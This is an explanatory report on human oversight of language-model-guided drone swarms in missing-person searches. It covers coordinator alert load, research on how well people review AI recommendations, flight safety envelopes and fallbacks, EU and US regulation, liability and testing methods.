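Search coordinators have no established limit on alarms, but control-room operators at chemical plants and refineries do. According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, the industry guide EEMUA 191 recommends an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, describes more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an alarm flood, which an operator can't manage effectively. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, adds in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out.

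A swarm could easily send more than six alerts an hour. Suppose seven drones each find four possible clues an hour and the system makes a plan for each clue. If it sends 43 percent of the plans to a person, as the Notre Dame gate did for clues near the active search, the coordinator gets about 12 alerts an hour. At three minutes each, they take 36 minutes.

The waiting time rises much faster than the number of alerts. If alerts arrive at random and the length of reviews varies widely, a standard formula gives the average wait before a review starts as

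wait = s × u ÷ (1 − u)

where s is the average length of a review and u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. At 12 alerts an hour, u is 0.6 and the wait is 4.5 minutes. At 18 alerts an hour, u is 0.9 and the wait is 27 minutes, about as long as many drones can fly. Even this assumes that the coordinator does nothing but answer alerts.

Experience with robot teams also suggests that the supervisor's attention becomes a limit before the technology does. *GURU* (2026) describes field studies by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which one person supervised 100 robots but repeatedly became overloaded. In *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021), one person supervised a team of robots searching tunnels for objects. The supervision was clearly useful, because the supervisor noticed that robots sometimes reported the wrong object or place, but the workload rose substantially as the team grew.

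Researchers use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many drones one person can control. *FleetScape* (2026) explains that fan-out depends on how long a drone can work (activity time) and how much attention it needs from the person (interaction time). If each drone can work for 12 minutes for every 2 minutes of attention, one person could in principle handle six. Six is an upper limit because several drones may need attention at once.

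To stay within the control-room benchmark, the system could send the coordinator only about one in five of the 28 plans an hour. It should choose the plans where review saves the most time. In the earlier example, asking about the dismissed backpack saved a net 13 minutes. Asking about a two-minute detour to a red object in a tree can't save more than two minutes, even with a perfect reviewer, so the drone should fly there and take the picture without asking.

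## How well people review a model's recommendations

Sending a decision to a person helps only if the person corrects enough of the model's errors. The argument for asking the coordinator about the dismissed backpack was based on the assumption that review would cut the chance of a wrong decision from 20 to 5 percent. If review cut it only to 17 percent, it would save an average of 0.03 × 120 = 3.6 minutes of search time. That is less than the roughly five minutes lost to review and delay, so the system would do better not to ask.

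### How review breaks down

Automation bias can lead a coordinator to approve a bad plan because the system proposed it, or to overlook something because the system raised no alarm. For example, the coordinator may never open the list of clues the model rejected.

Another problem is that reviewers can lose situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. A coordinator who only approves plans may lose track of which side of the valley the teams have covered, and so miss that a new plan repeats an old one. Catching up takes time. In their review of earlier work, Zhou and colleagues describe disaster drills in which professionals spent a disproportionate amount of time working out where the robot was and what its camera was showing.

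Alert fatigue has roughly the opposite effect to automation bias. After many false or trivial alerts, people pay less attention to the next one, even if it is correct.

Time pressure probably makes all of this worse. It leaves a coordinator less time to check a plan against the map or catch up on the search, and when several alerts arrive together, each gets less attention. The robot and dispatcher experiments below did not vary time pressure on its own, so they can't measure the size of its effect.

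### The robot that led people to the back exit

Much of the worry about overtrust in emergencies goes back to a Georgia Tech experiment that Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) describe in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*. In the main experiment, a robot led each of 26 volunteers to a conference room to fill in a survey. Half of them saw it make mistakes on the way, which included going into the wrong room and driving in circles, according to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* Then artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. All 26 volunteers followed the robot when it pointed to an exit at the back of the building, although they had come in through a doorway marked with exit signs.

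The researchers also tested more extreme robot failures with a few other people. An experimenter told several volunteers that the robot had broken down, and they followed it anyway. When the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people did not leave the way they had come in.

Only about 13 people in the main experiment had seen the robot fail. Even if all 13 followed it, the true rate could be as low as 79 percent. Following it may also have been reasonable, since the familiar way out led into the smoke and a robot that is bad at finding a meeting room may still be able to find the exits. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations the researchers considered, including that the volunteers felt no real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. *Using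 Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) raises a similar problem with staged emergencies in general, which is that people know they are taking part in an experiment.

Other tests by members of the same group had different results. In *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette and Wagner (2015) found that trust fell significantly after a single failure. In *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, Nayyar and Wagner (2020) gave 480 people 40 seconds each to get out of an office in an online simulation. In half of the conditions, a crowd ran the opposite way from where the robot pointed. The table shows how many people followed a robot that offered to lead them out.

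| Robot's earlier performance | No crowd | Crowd running the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Went straight to the meeting room | 75% | 45% |
| Took a roundabout route | 60% | 12% |

When the robots stayed in place and only pointed the way, at most 27 percent of people followed them, so people don't trust robots unconditionally. They took a robot's earlier mistake into account, especially when they had another source of information. But people who followed the crowd weren't carefully checking the robot's directions, because nobody could see where either route led.

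*Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) reports a later experiment with a real robot and a surprise smoke alarm, in which 95 percent of participants followed the robot to a distant, less familiar exit. This confirms that people readily follow a robot during an alarm, but the overall figure is weak evidence of what they do after seeing the robot fail. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* repeated an earlier physical experiment in virtual reality and found closely matching exit choices and levels of trust, so researchers could use virtual reality to test many more kinds of failure.

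Students in a simulated fire are also poor substitutes for search coordinators. Mott and Williams, in *How Can Dog Handlers Help Us Understand the Future of Wilderness Search*, interviewed three search dog handlers, and all three described trusting the dog too little as the usual mistake. One handler's dog tried to pull him up the mountain to where two lost men were, but the command post insisted that the team stay in its assigned area, and he did not argue. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a military field study, participants often questioned a robot's ethical advice, and none mentioned following it blindly. People don't always notice what has influenced them, though, so what the participants said is weaker evidence than a record of their decisions.

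### Do people and models do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI's help. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, which measures them in standard deviations. A g of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

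| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| Same, when people alone did better than the AI | +0.46 |
| Same, when the AI alone did better than people | −0.54 |

AI help usually improved people's performance, but on average, letting either the person or the AI decide alone, whichever was more accurate, would have worked better. The loss was slightly larger (−0.27) when people chose from a fixed list, as they do in most field decisions. Part of the loss may be a statistical effect, because picking the higher of two imprecisely measured scores tends to slightly overestimate the better performer.

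One set of experiments in the meta-analysis shows why relative skill matters. The AI was right 73 percent of the time in each. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI's help, so they would have done better to follow the AI every time. When classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with help. If their errors were independent of the AI's, at least one of the two would have been right about 95 percent of the time, so to reach 90 percent, participants must have been good at judging when to believe the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at making this judgment.

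Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, ask why a person should be involved when the AI is more accurate and no ethical or legal reason requires one. Answering this for search decisions first requires measuring how often experienced coordinators and a current model make inappropriate decisions on the same cases. The answer could differ by task. For example, comparing a pair of glasses with a family photograph resembles face matching, and *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports that people with AI help did not outperform the AI alone in any of the earlier face-matching studies it discusses.

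*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, September 2026) is a more optimistic reanalysis of the same experiments. In a typical study, participants made about 30 decisions without ever learning which were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. When people got both explanations from the AI and feedback on the outcome, people and the AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.30, though the range of uncertainty includes zero). With explanations but no feedback, they did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). None of the studies randomly assigned feedback, so something else about them could explain the difference.

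If feedback matters, search coordinators are at a disadvantage, because they may never learn whether a clue they dismissed was genuine. Teams can provide feedback in training instead. Dog handlers do this with double-blind exercises, in which neither the handler nor the tester knows where the hidden person is. A team could test its coordinators in the same way on a mix of right and wrong model recommendations, then show them the answers.

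### When people have to question the model themselves

In most of those experiments, people saw a finished recommendation. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), tested people who had to get a recommendation by talking to a chatbot. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, and 1,298 adults in the UK named possible conditions and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all models from 2024, or whatever they would normally use at home. Each group provided 600 answers.

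When the models received the whole scenario directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2 percent. People without a chatbot did no worse at choosing a course of action and were clearly better at naming a condition, which they did in somewhat under half of cases.

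Information was lost in both directions between people and the models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of conversations, often because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete. People also failed to use much of what the models told them. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct. People's final lists were shorter, but only 39 percent of the conditions on them were correct, so people filtered out very few of the errors.

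A search system that reads photographs and maps directly avoids the first loss, but a relative describing the hiker to a chatbot would not. The second loss is more relevant to a coordinator, who also has to separate good suggestions from bad ones but would know far more about searching than the participants knew about medicine. Training may make a large difference. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those without.

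Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with language models playing patients. These simulated users did better than the real ones, and their results hardly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult. So developers can't rely on simulated coordinators to learn how well real ones would review a model's plans.

### What emergency dispatchers did with AI advice

Emergency dispatchers, like search coordinators, make urgent decisions from incomplete reports. In Copenhagen, a machine-learning program analysed emergency calls and showed an alert when it detected a possible cardiac arrest. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in which these alerts were randomly shown or hidden during live calls. Dispatchers recognised 93.1 percent of 318 confirmed cardiac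 arrests when they could see the alert, and 90.5 percent of 336 when they could not. The true effect could be anything from a slight loss to a gain of almost seven percentage points.

In 22 cases, the dispatcher relied on the program too little and missed a cardiac arrest despite a correct alert on the screen. Alert fatigue is a plausible reason, since 82 percent of the alerts were false, but the dispatchers may also have distrusted the program from the start.

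A trial in Sweden had a slightly better result. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, studied 1,245 situations in which several low-priority patients were waiting for the next free ambulance. When a program marked the patient with the highest estimated risk, dispatchers sent the ambulance to the sickest patient (or one of them, if there was a tie) 68.3 percent of the time, against 62.5 percent without the program. The gain was barely statistically significant. In an earlier simulation, the program alone was right 70.3 percent of the time, so there is no sign that dispatchers improved on its recommendations.

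The timing of the advice may partly explain the difference between the trials. The Copenhagen alerts appeared on the screen while dispatchers were busy with a caller, whereas the Swedish dispatchers pressed a button for advice when they had an ambulance to send. The Swedish trial also excluded cases in which the patient's location mattered or someone was outdoors and at risk of hypothermia, the factors that matter most in a search.

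Neither program was a language model. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, a September 2026 review by Lee, Kim and Chang, found 18 studies published since 2021. Only two were randomised trials, and they showed no consistent improvement. Two other studies used language models as their main AI model, one with written scenarios and one with simulated calls.

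None of the experiments described here tested a model's recommendations during a live search for a missing person. According to Zhou and colleagues, researchers have mostly tested search robots in controlled or simulated settings. The figures from evacuations, medicine and dispatch are therefore a poor guide to how well coordinators perform, though they are a reason to measure it.

### Ways to organise the review

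A coordinator could assess the backpack before seeing the model's rating. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how often people keep their first judgment after hearing a robot's opinion. In a simulated drone mission, 135 people briefly saw images marked as containing enemies or civilians, then had to recall how one of the images had been marked. After they answered, a humanoid robot gave a randomly chosen opinion, and they could change their answer.

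When the robot disagreed, people changed 58 percent of their answers, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent. These figures imply that they changed about 53 percent of their right answers and 72 percent of their wrong ones, so they had some sense of when they were wrong, but not nearly enough to keep their accuracy from falling. They were also less confident in the answers they changed (49 percent on average) than in those they kept (66 percent).

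Nobody told the participants that the robot's opinions were random, and they never learned which answers were right. With a reliable adviser, changing an uncertain answer would have been sensible. The experiment also had no group that saw the robot's opinion first, so judging first may still be better than seeing the recommendation first. Judging first has the clear advantage of letting the system record the coordinator's answers before and after seeing the recommendation, and later calculate how often it led the coordinator to change a correct decision to a wrong one.

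The system could show the photograph, the walking time and the matching items from the hiker's description, and leave the conclusion to the coordinator. Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding explanations or confidence scores to the AI's advice made no significant difference on average, but people in those experiments generally still saw the AI's answer. Only three experiments assigned people and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their average result was positive but too uncertain to rely on (g = 0.22). Zhou and colleagues cite research in which more detailed displays could make people more accurate but also slowed them down.

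**Adding a second reviewer.** Two people who each miss 20 percent of the model's errors would together miss only 4 percent if their mistakes were independent. In practice, the second person often hears the first one's opinion, so their mistakes may not be independent. *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers* compared calls that dispatchers handled alone with calls in which a nurse supported them. When dispatchers worked alone, they agreed with the ambulance crew's later assessment more often and were less likely to underestimate the urgency. The nurses may have joined the more difficult calls, so the study doesn't show that they made decisions worse, but it does suggest that a second opinion doesn't guarantee better decisions.

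The share of bad plans a coordinator stops depends partly on whether silence counts as consent. Suppose the coordinator catches 60 percent of the bad plans they review, but sees only half of the notices before a 30-second deadline. If silence counts as consent, the coordinator would catch only 30 percent of all bad plans. Requiring approval would keep the rate at 60 percent, as long as the coordinator doesn't start approving everything to clear the queue, but half of the good plans would have to wait more than 30 seconds.

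The Copenhagen trial gives a rough idea of how much the choice of rule matters, although it did not compare the two. In that trial, an alert had no effect if the dispatcher ignored it. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that acting on every alert, including the hidden ones, would have caught 54 more cardiac arrests and required 1,519 more full emergency responses, about 28 per additional arrest. This would have raised urgent ambulance dispatches by 2.7 percent. Silent consent might therefore make sense when a false alarm does much less harm than a miss, as with an alert about a possible cardiac arrest or a short detour to photograph a clue, but it makes little sense for a plan to abandon a search area.

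### When an imperfect reviewer still helps

Reviewers can be useful even if they are no more accurate than the model, as long as they make different mistakes. Suppose the model assesses 100 clues and gets 20 wrong. If a coordinator reviews all 100, corrects 10 of the errors and wrongly overturns 4 of the 80 correct assessments, 14 errors remain.

| Situation | Errors before review | Corrected | Added | Errors after review |
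|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator catches half of the errors | 20 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Coordinator shares most of the model's errors and catches a tenth | 20 | 2 | 4 | 22 |
| Better model, coordinator catches half | 5 | 2.5 | 4.75 | 7.25 |

In the second row, the coordinator might see the same blurred photograph as the model and be misled by the same shadow. A coordinator who has just spoken to the hiker's family is more likely to catch an error, because the family's information is new. Similarly, in the LLM-CRF experiment, operators who knew about a weather alert could correct a plan that didn't account for it.

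In the third row, the coordinator is no worse than before, but the model now makes so few mistakes that review adds more errors than it removes. At these rates, review reduces errors only if the model is wrong more than 9 percent of the time. A team that switches to a better model should therefore measure whether reviewing every decision still helps.

Counting errors can be misleading, however, because some errors do more harm than others. If all 100 decisions were dismissals of clues, each corrected error would save a lead worth 120 minutes, and each added error would waste a 20-minute flight. Review would then save 1,120 minutes in the first row and 205 minutes in the third, even though it increases the number of errors in the third. At two minutes per clue, the reviews take 200 minutes, so reviewing every dismissal is clearly worthwhile with the weaker model but barely so with the better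 one.

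## Limits set outside the model: flight rules, fallback and law

Some safeguards apply regardless of how well the model reasons or how carefully the coordinator reviews its plans. A program on the drone can keep it out of a no-fly zone whatever the reason for the flight, and aviation law makes a person answerable for the flight no matter who or what planned it.

### Safety envelopes and runtime assurance

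CAIRN's safety envelope sets a minimum altitude, a maximum distance from the launch point, areas the drone must stay inside or outside, and a battery reserve. Cleland-Huang and colleagues designed it so that no plan can break these limits, however persuasive the language model's rationale.

Engineers can enforce limits like these through runtime assurance, which suits software too complex to verify fully in advance. In a common design, a monitor compares the drone's position, speed and battery level with the limits many times a second. When the drone gets too close to a limit, the monitor switches control to a much simpler backup program that engineers have verified and that can do only a few things, such as stop, climb or fly home.

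The monitor has to act early enough for the backup to work. For a no-fly zone, the distance at which it must take over is roughly

distance = v × t + v² ÷ (2 × a) + position error

where v is the drone's speed, t is the time it takes to react and a is how hard it can brake. A drone flying at 10 metres per second that reacts in half a second and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared needs 5 + 20 = 25 metres. With a position error of 5 metres, the monitor must take over 30 metres from the boundary. A language model that took 12 seconds to answer would let the drone fly 120 metres first, so the monitor can't wait for one.

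The battery limit also has to change during the flight. From three kilometres away, the same drone needs 5 minutes to get home in still air but more than 8 against a headwind of 4 metres per second. With a reserve of 10 minutes, it should turn back in that headwind when it has about 18 minutes of battery left, rather than the 15 that would be enough in still air.

A verified backup can still crash a drone if its data are wrong. For example, if it measures the return altitude from a launch point in a valley, it may fly the drone into the hillside. The red-hat study did not test this part of CAIRN, because the researchers left out take-off and collision avoidance to make the simulation run faster.

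Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues note that other researchers have turned instructions in ordinary language into rules that a program can enforce during a flight. A coordinator could say "stay away from the helicopter landing site" and get a no-fly zone. If a language model does the translating, however, the program will enforce any mistake in the translation, so the coordinator should see the zone on the map and confirm it before take-off.

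Somebody also needs the authority to change a limit. CAIRN can request an operator's approval to fly into prohibited airspace, for instance to reach a capsized boat, but its envelope is supposed to block such flights absolutely. These two rules are consistent only if a person, and not the model, can redraw the no-fly zone. The operator would normally also need permission from whoever controls the airspace, since a rescue helicopter may be heading to the same boat.

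### A safe flight that wastes the last hour of daylight

Suppose the teams have searched the valley without success, the probability that our hiker is on the ridge is now 73 percent, and an hour of daylight is left. The only available drone can fly for 60 minutes. The model mistakes a blue cool bag at a picnic site for the hiker's backpack and proposes a search there. The picnic site is across a flooded river, so the chance that the hiker is there is about 1 percent.

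| Limit | Setting | The proposed flight |
|---|---|---|
| No-fly zone | 500 m around the helicopter landing site | Passes 900 m from it |
| Minimum altitude | 40 m above the ground | 60 m |
| Maximum range | 6 km | 3 km |
| Battery reserve | 10 minutes | Lands with 14 minutes left |

The flight satisfies every limit. It takes 5 minutes each way and leaves 36 minutes to search. If the drone has a 75 percent chance of detecting the hiker at the picnic site, the probability of success is 0.01 × 0.75, or less than 1 percent. With the same 36 minutes over the ridge and a 50 percent chance of detection, the probability would have been 0.73 × 0.5, or about 37 percent. By the time the drone lands and someone changes its battery, there is too little light left to search the ridge.

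No stricter setting would have fixed this. A two-kilometre range limit would have stopped the flight, but it would also have stopped a good search three kilometres away. Catching the mistake requires checking the decision itself, for example with a cognition envelope.

### How long the checks take

GPT-4o took about 12 seconds per clue in the Notre Dame pipeline but 30 to 45 seconds per stage in CAIRN. The difference probably comes from the software around the model, the length of the prompts or the connection. A team can't predict the delay from the model alone and has to measure it in the field.

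Computing the probability map adds to the delay. On a server with 26 processors, this took an average of 3 seconds for a region of about one square kilometre and a minute for one of about 66 square kilometres. With the larger region, a plan would be ready about 72 seconds after the drone photographed the clue. At 10 metres per second, the drone would by then have flown another 720 metres along its route. It would fly between 1.5 and 2.3 kilometres during CAIRN's five reasoning stages.

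These delays are tolerable if the drone keeps searching meanwhile. The map should also take much less time in practice, because the terrain doesn't change during a search and the program could process it before take-off. The model's delay matters more for a short detour, such as the two-minute trip to the red object in the tree. A simple rule that lets the drone photograph any unexplained object within, say, 200 metres would be quicker and give the model a better picture.

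### When the model, the link or the reviewer does not answer

Cleland-Huang and colleagues planned to run the local planner on the drone. The language model, the strategy probabilities and the planner for the whole swarm would run at the ground station, connected to the drones by a mesh radio network. Their drones can fly for 40 or 60 minutes at distances of up to four miles. A drone that loses its radio link behind a ridge also loses access to the model, the probabilities and the human reviewer, so the fallback has to be on the drone.

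CAIRN detects badly formatted answers from the language model and repairs or regenerates them. When it needs human input, it shows the question on the screen and waits, but the paper gives no time limit or rule for a lost link. The Notre Dame pipeline keeps the drone on its current task, which is a sensible start but doesn't settle what happens when that task ends. The following defaults would fill these gaps, though nobody has tested them in a search.

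| What fails | At first | If the failure continues |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Ask once more and keep flying the planned search | Send the photograph to the coordinator, marked "not assessed" |
| The radio link | Finish the current stretch of an approved search and store all images | Fly back to where the link last worked, then home by an agreed route |
| The reviewer | Keep searching nearby and alert a second person | Take only an action approved in advance, and leave the question open |

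A drone without a link to the command post shouldn't start anything new. The command post can't tell it to make way for a helicopter, so the crew needs to know in advance which route and altitude the drone will take home. If a helicopter is already in the area, the drone should stop searching and leave at once.

The battery sets the deadline for a reviewer:

time to answer = battery left − flight home − reserve − time the task needs

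Suppose the drone has 25 minutes of battery left, is 5 minutes from home and must keep 10 minutes in reserve. If searching the stream takes 6 minutes, the coordinator has 4 minutes to answer. The screen should show that countdown, because a coordinator who gets 12 alerts an hour might take 4 or 5 minutes to open the question.

If no answer arrives by the deadline, a short detour to take a photograph can go ahead, but moving the last known point or calling off the search still needs an answer. If the model has dismissed a clue, a lack of reply shouldn't count as agreement, so the photograph should stay on the list of open questions.

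Approvals should expire, because a plan that was safe when the coordinator approved it may no longer leave enough battery after ten minutes without a link. If a radio failure makes a drone turn back halfway, the system should mark only the ground it covered as searched. Otherwise, the system would lower the estimated probability that the missing person is in an area nobody has searched.

### The EU's rules on high-risk AI

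The EU's AI Act puts the strictest duties on uses it lists as high-risk. Point 5(d) of the list covers AI used to evaluate emergency calls, dispatch or prioritise emergency services, and triage emergency patients. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) add that emergency services may include organisations that provide search and rescue. National law determines which organisations count, so coverage of volunteer mountain rescue teams may vary by country, though police search teams are almost certainly covered.

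A system can be on the high-risk list even if a person makes the decisions. In one of the Commission's examples, software that recommends how to allocate staff to a wildfire is high-risk even though it only supports human decisions. Another example, a commander's display that combines data from responders, rescue robots and drones to show where casualties are, is exempt because it presents facts without ranking anyone. The table applies the Commission's draft to a search.

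| Use in a search | Likely status | Closest example in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Rating urgency from a relative's emergency call | High-risk | Software that sorts emergency calls by urgency |
| Recommending which team to send where | High-risk | Advice on sending staff to a wildfire |
| Sorting casualties by urgency | High-risk | Software that prioritises patients in emergency departments |
| Rating the backpack's relevance | Doubtful | None that fits well |
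| Turning a drone towards the stream | Doubtful | None that fits well |
| Showing finds on a map | Exempt | The commander's display |
| Transcribing an emergency call | Not on the list | Transcription that picks out keywords |

The Notre Dame pipeline combines the two doubtful uses. A relevance rating goes beyond presenting facts, but the draft also exempts software that interprets weather risks before a probable emergency if analysts and a commander confirm the assessment. A provider could argue that a rating similarly prepares for a human decision. That argument is much weaker if a rating can redirect a drone without anyone's approval. But it isn't clear that turning an uncrewed drone already in the air counts as dispatching an emergency service.

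Under Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act, a system on the high-risk list can't use the exemptions if it profiles people. EU data protection law counts using personal data to predict someone's location or movements as profiling. Software that predicts a missing hiker's route from their age, health and habits seems to fit that definition, so it may be ineligible for the exemptions.

*High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), a commentary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, explains that the guidelines will remain non-binding even in their final form, that there is no timetable for adopting them, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

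Article 14 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every decision, so a drone that acts unless someone objects could comply. But oversight would hardly be effective if the only overseer is on the radio and never sees the 30-second notice.

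None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but the technical standards were late, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them:

- New systems for the listed uses must comply from 2 December 2027.
- AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, must comply from 2 August 2028 if it is high-risk.
- Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

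A police force that starts using a clue-rating system in October 2027 could therefore have almost three years before the duties apply. A private rescue charity might never have to comply if its system stays unchanged and was not intended for public authorities. Neither can be sure whether replacing GPT-4o with a newer model would count as a change to the design.

Organisations that use AI must already take measures to support the AI literacy of their staff and of others who operate it for them, which probably includes volunteers. Once the high-risk duties start, public authorities will also have to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, according to the legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*.

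The drone itself comes under aviation law. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended Act, shows that only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to AI in products such as aircraft, but the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. AI that prevents collisions would probably be such a component, but a clue-rating model would not, because its purpose is to find someone, not to keep the flight safe.

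### US rules for federal agencies

In the United States, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), sets rules for "high-impact" AI. It binds federal agencies such as the National Park Service and the Coast Guard, but not the county sheriffs and volunteers who run many land searches.

A law firm's summary, *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects interests such as human health and safety or public safety. Each agency makes the final decision on whether a system is high-impact. Agencies must test high-impact systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train operators and provide human oversight.

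Casualty triage is the clearest case of high-impact AI. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* reports that the memo presumes AI is high-impact when it affects patient diagnosis, risk assessment, treatment or the allocation of care. Deciding where to look for a missing person also affects health and safety, so a model's classification there depends on whether its output is a principal basis for the decision.

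The federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has interpreted that phrase for hiring. According to its *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, a system generally falls outside the high-impact category if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result, but human oversight alone isn't enough. If the same reading applied to searches, the rules might not cover a system if a park ranger checked the photograph, the walking time and the hiker's description before sending a team. They would cover a system if the ranger simply pressed "approve". They would also cover one that redirected a drone by itself, at least if the redirection significantly affected the search.

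By contrast, the Commission treats advice on sending staff to a fire as high-risk however carefully people review it. The American test better reflects what determines whether a review catches errors, but it is harder to apply because the same software could change category when staff get busier.

### The remote pilot

Most small drones in the US fly under the Federal Aviation Administration's Part 107 rules. With limited exceptions, people on the ground must be able to see the drone, according to Flying's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. A certified remote pilot is directly responsible for the flight and, without a waiver, can fly only one drone at a time. Public agencies can apply for separate authorisations, and the FAA can speed up approvals in an emergency.

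CAIRN's seven-drone search would therefore need special permission. Flying its drones to their full range would too, because nobody can see a small drone from four miles away. A language model can't be the remote pilot. If the model turns the drone towards the stream, the pilot is still responsible for the flight and must be able to override the model.

A proposed set of rules, Part 108, would make it routine to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight. According to the business aviation association NBAA (2025), the proposal includes operating rules for public safety. AirData, a drone software company, says the rules would shift responsibility from the individual pilot to the operating organisation and support highly automated flight. This would suit a swarm much better, because one person can't meaningfully fly seven drones.

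Part 108 is not yet in force. The FAA sent the final rule to the White House for review on 10 July 2026, and its text was not public then (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). On 3 December, the rule was still under review, with a deadline that month (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). AirData expects full implementation to take about a year after publication.

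Europe's common drone rules generally don't cover search and rescue flights that public authorities carry out or commission, unless a country chooses to apply them. So European teams have to check their national law.

### Who answers for a wrong decision

Responsibility stays with people and organisations, because a language model cannot be sued and has no pilot's certificate to lose. Suppose the model classifies the blue backpack as irrelevant, the drone flies on, and searchers find the hiker dead beside the stream two days later. The remote pilot answers for the flight, which was legal and safe. The coordinator answers for the search but may never have seen the photograph. The organisation has to justify its choice to let a model discard clues without review. The developer may be liable if the software was defective.

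The EU's new product liability directive, 2024/2853, strengthens claims against developers. It covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and doesn't require an injured person to prove negligence. The hiker's family would still have to show that the software was defective and that the defect caused the death. A model that misses some clues isn't necessarily defective, and the hiker might have died even if a team had set out at once.

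Claims against public rescuers can also fail because the rescuers' decisions were discretionary. In Johnson v. United States Department of the Interior (1991), a federal appeals court held on this ground that the family of a dead climber could not sue the government over park rangers' decisions about whether and when to start a rescue. It isn't clear how a court would treat a decision that a ranger left to software. An agency could argue that choosing the software was itself discretionary, but a family could reply that nobody exercised any judgement about the backpack.

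An inquest or internal review would have to establish who knew what, and when. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues recommend recording the inputs, checks, confidence and outcome of each decision. The record should also contain the model version, any unanswered alerts, each moment when the safety envelope took over, and the photographs of clues the model dismissed. Without those images, an investigator might never learn that a drone had photographed the backpack.

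## How reliability is tested and what the tests leave out

An inquest examines one decision after it has gone wrong, so a team that wants to know how often a system makes bad decisions has to test it in advance. The team can use written vignettes, replays of past searches, simulations, staged field trials or live use. Each method is closer to a real search than the one before, and most take longer per decision.

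### From written cases to live searches

With a vignette, testers can change a single fact, such as the colour of the backpack, and see whether the model's answer changes. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues chose vignettes for their speed. A realistic mission in their simulator takes from 15 minutes to more than an hour, so 350 missions would take at least 87 hours, while the pipeline could process 350 clues in about 70 minutes.

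Vignettes are a limited test because their writers have already decided which facts matter. The Notre Dame team had to invent clothing and weather where news reports gave few details, and left out footprints, crushed grass and the beeping of a phone. A vignette also ends when the model answers, so it can't show the consequences of that answer, such as a drone spending the last hour of daylight searching the wrong place.

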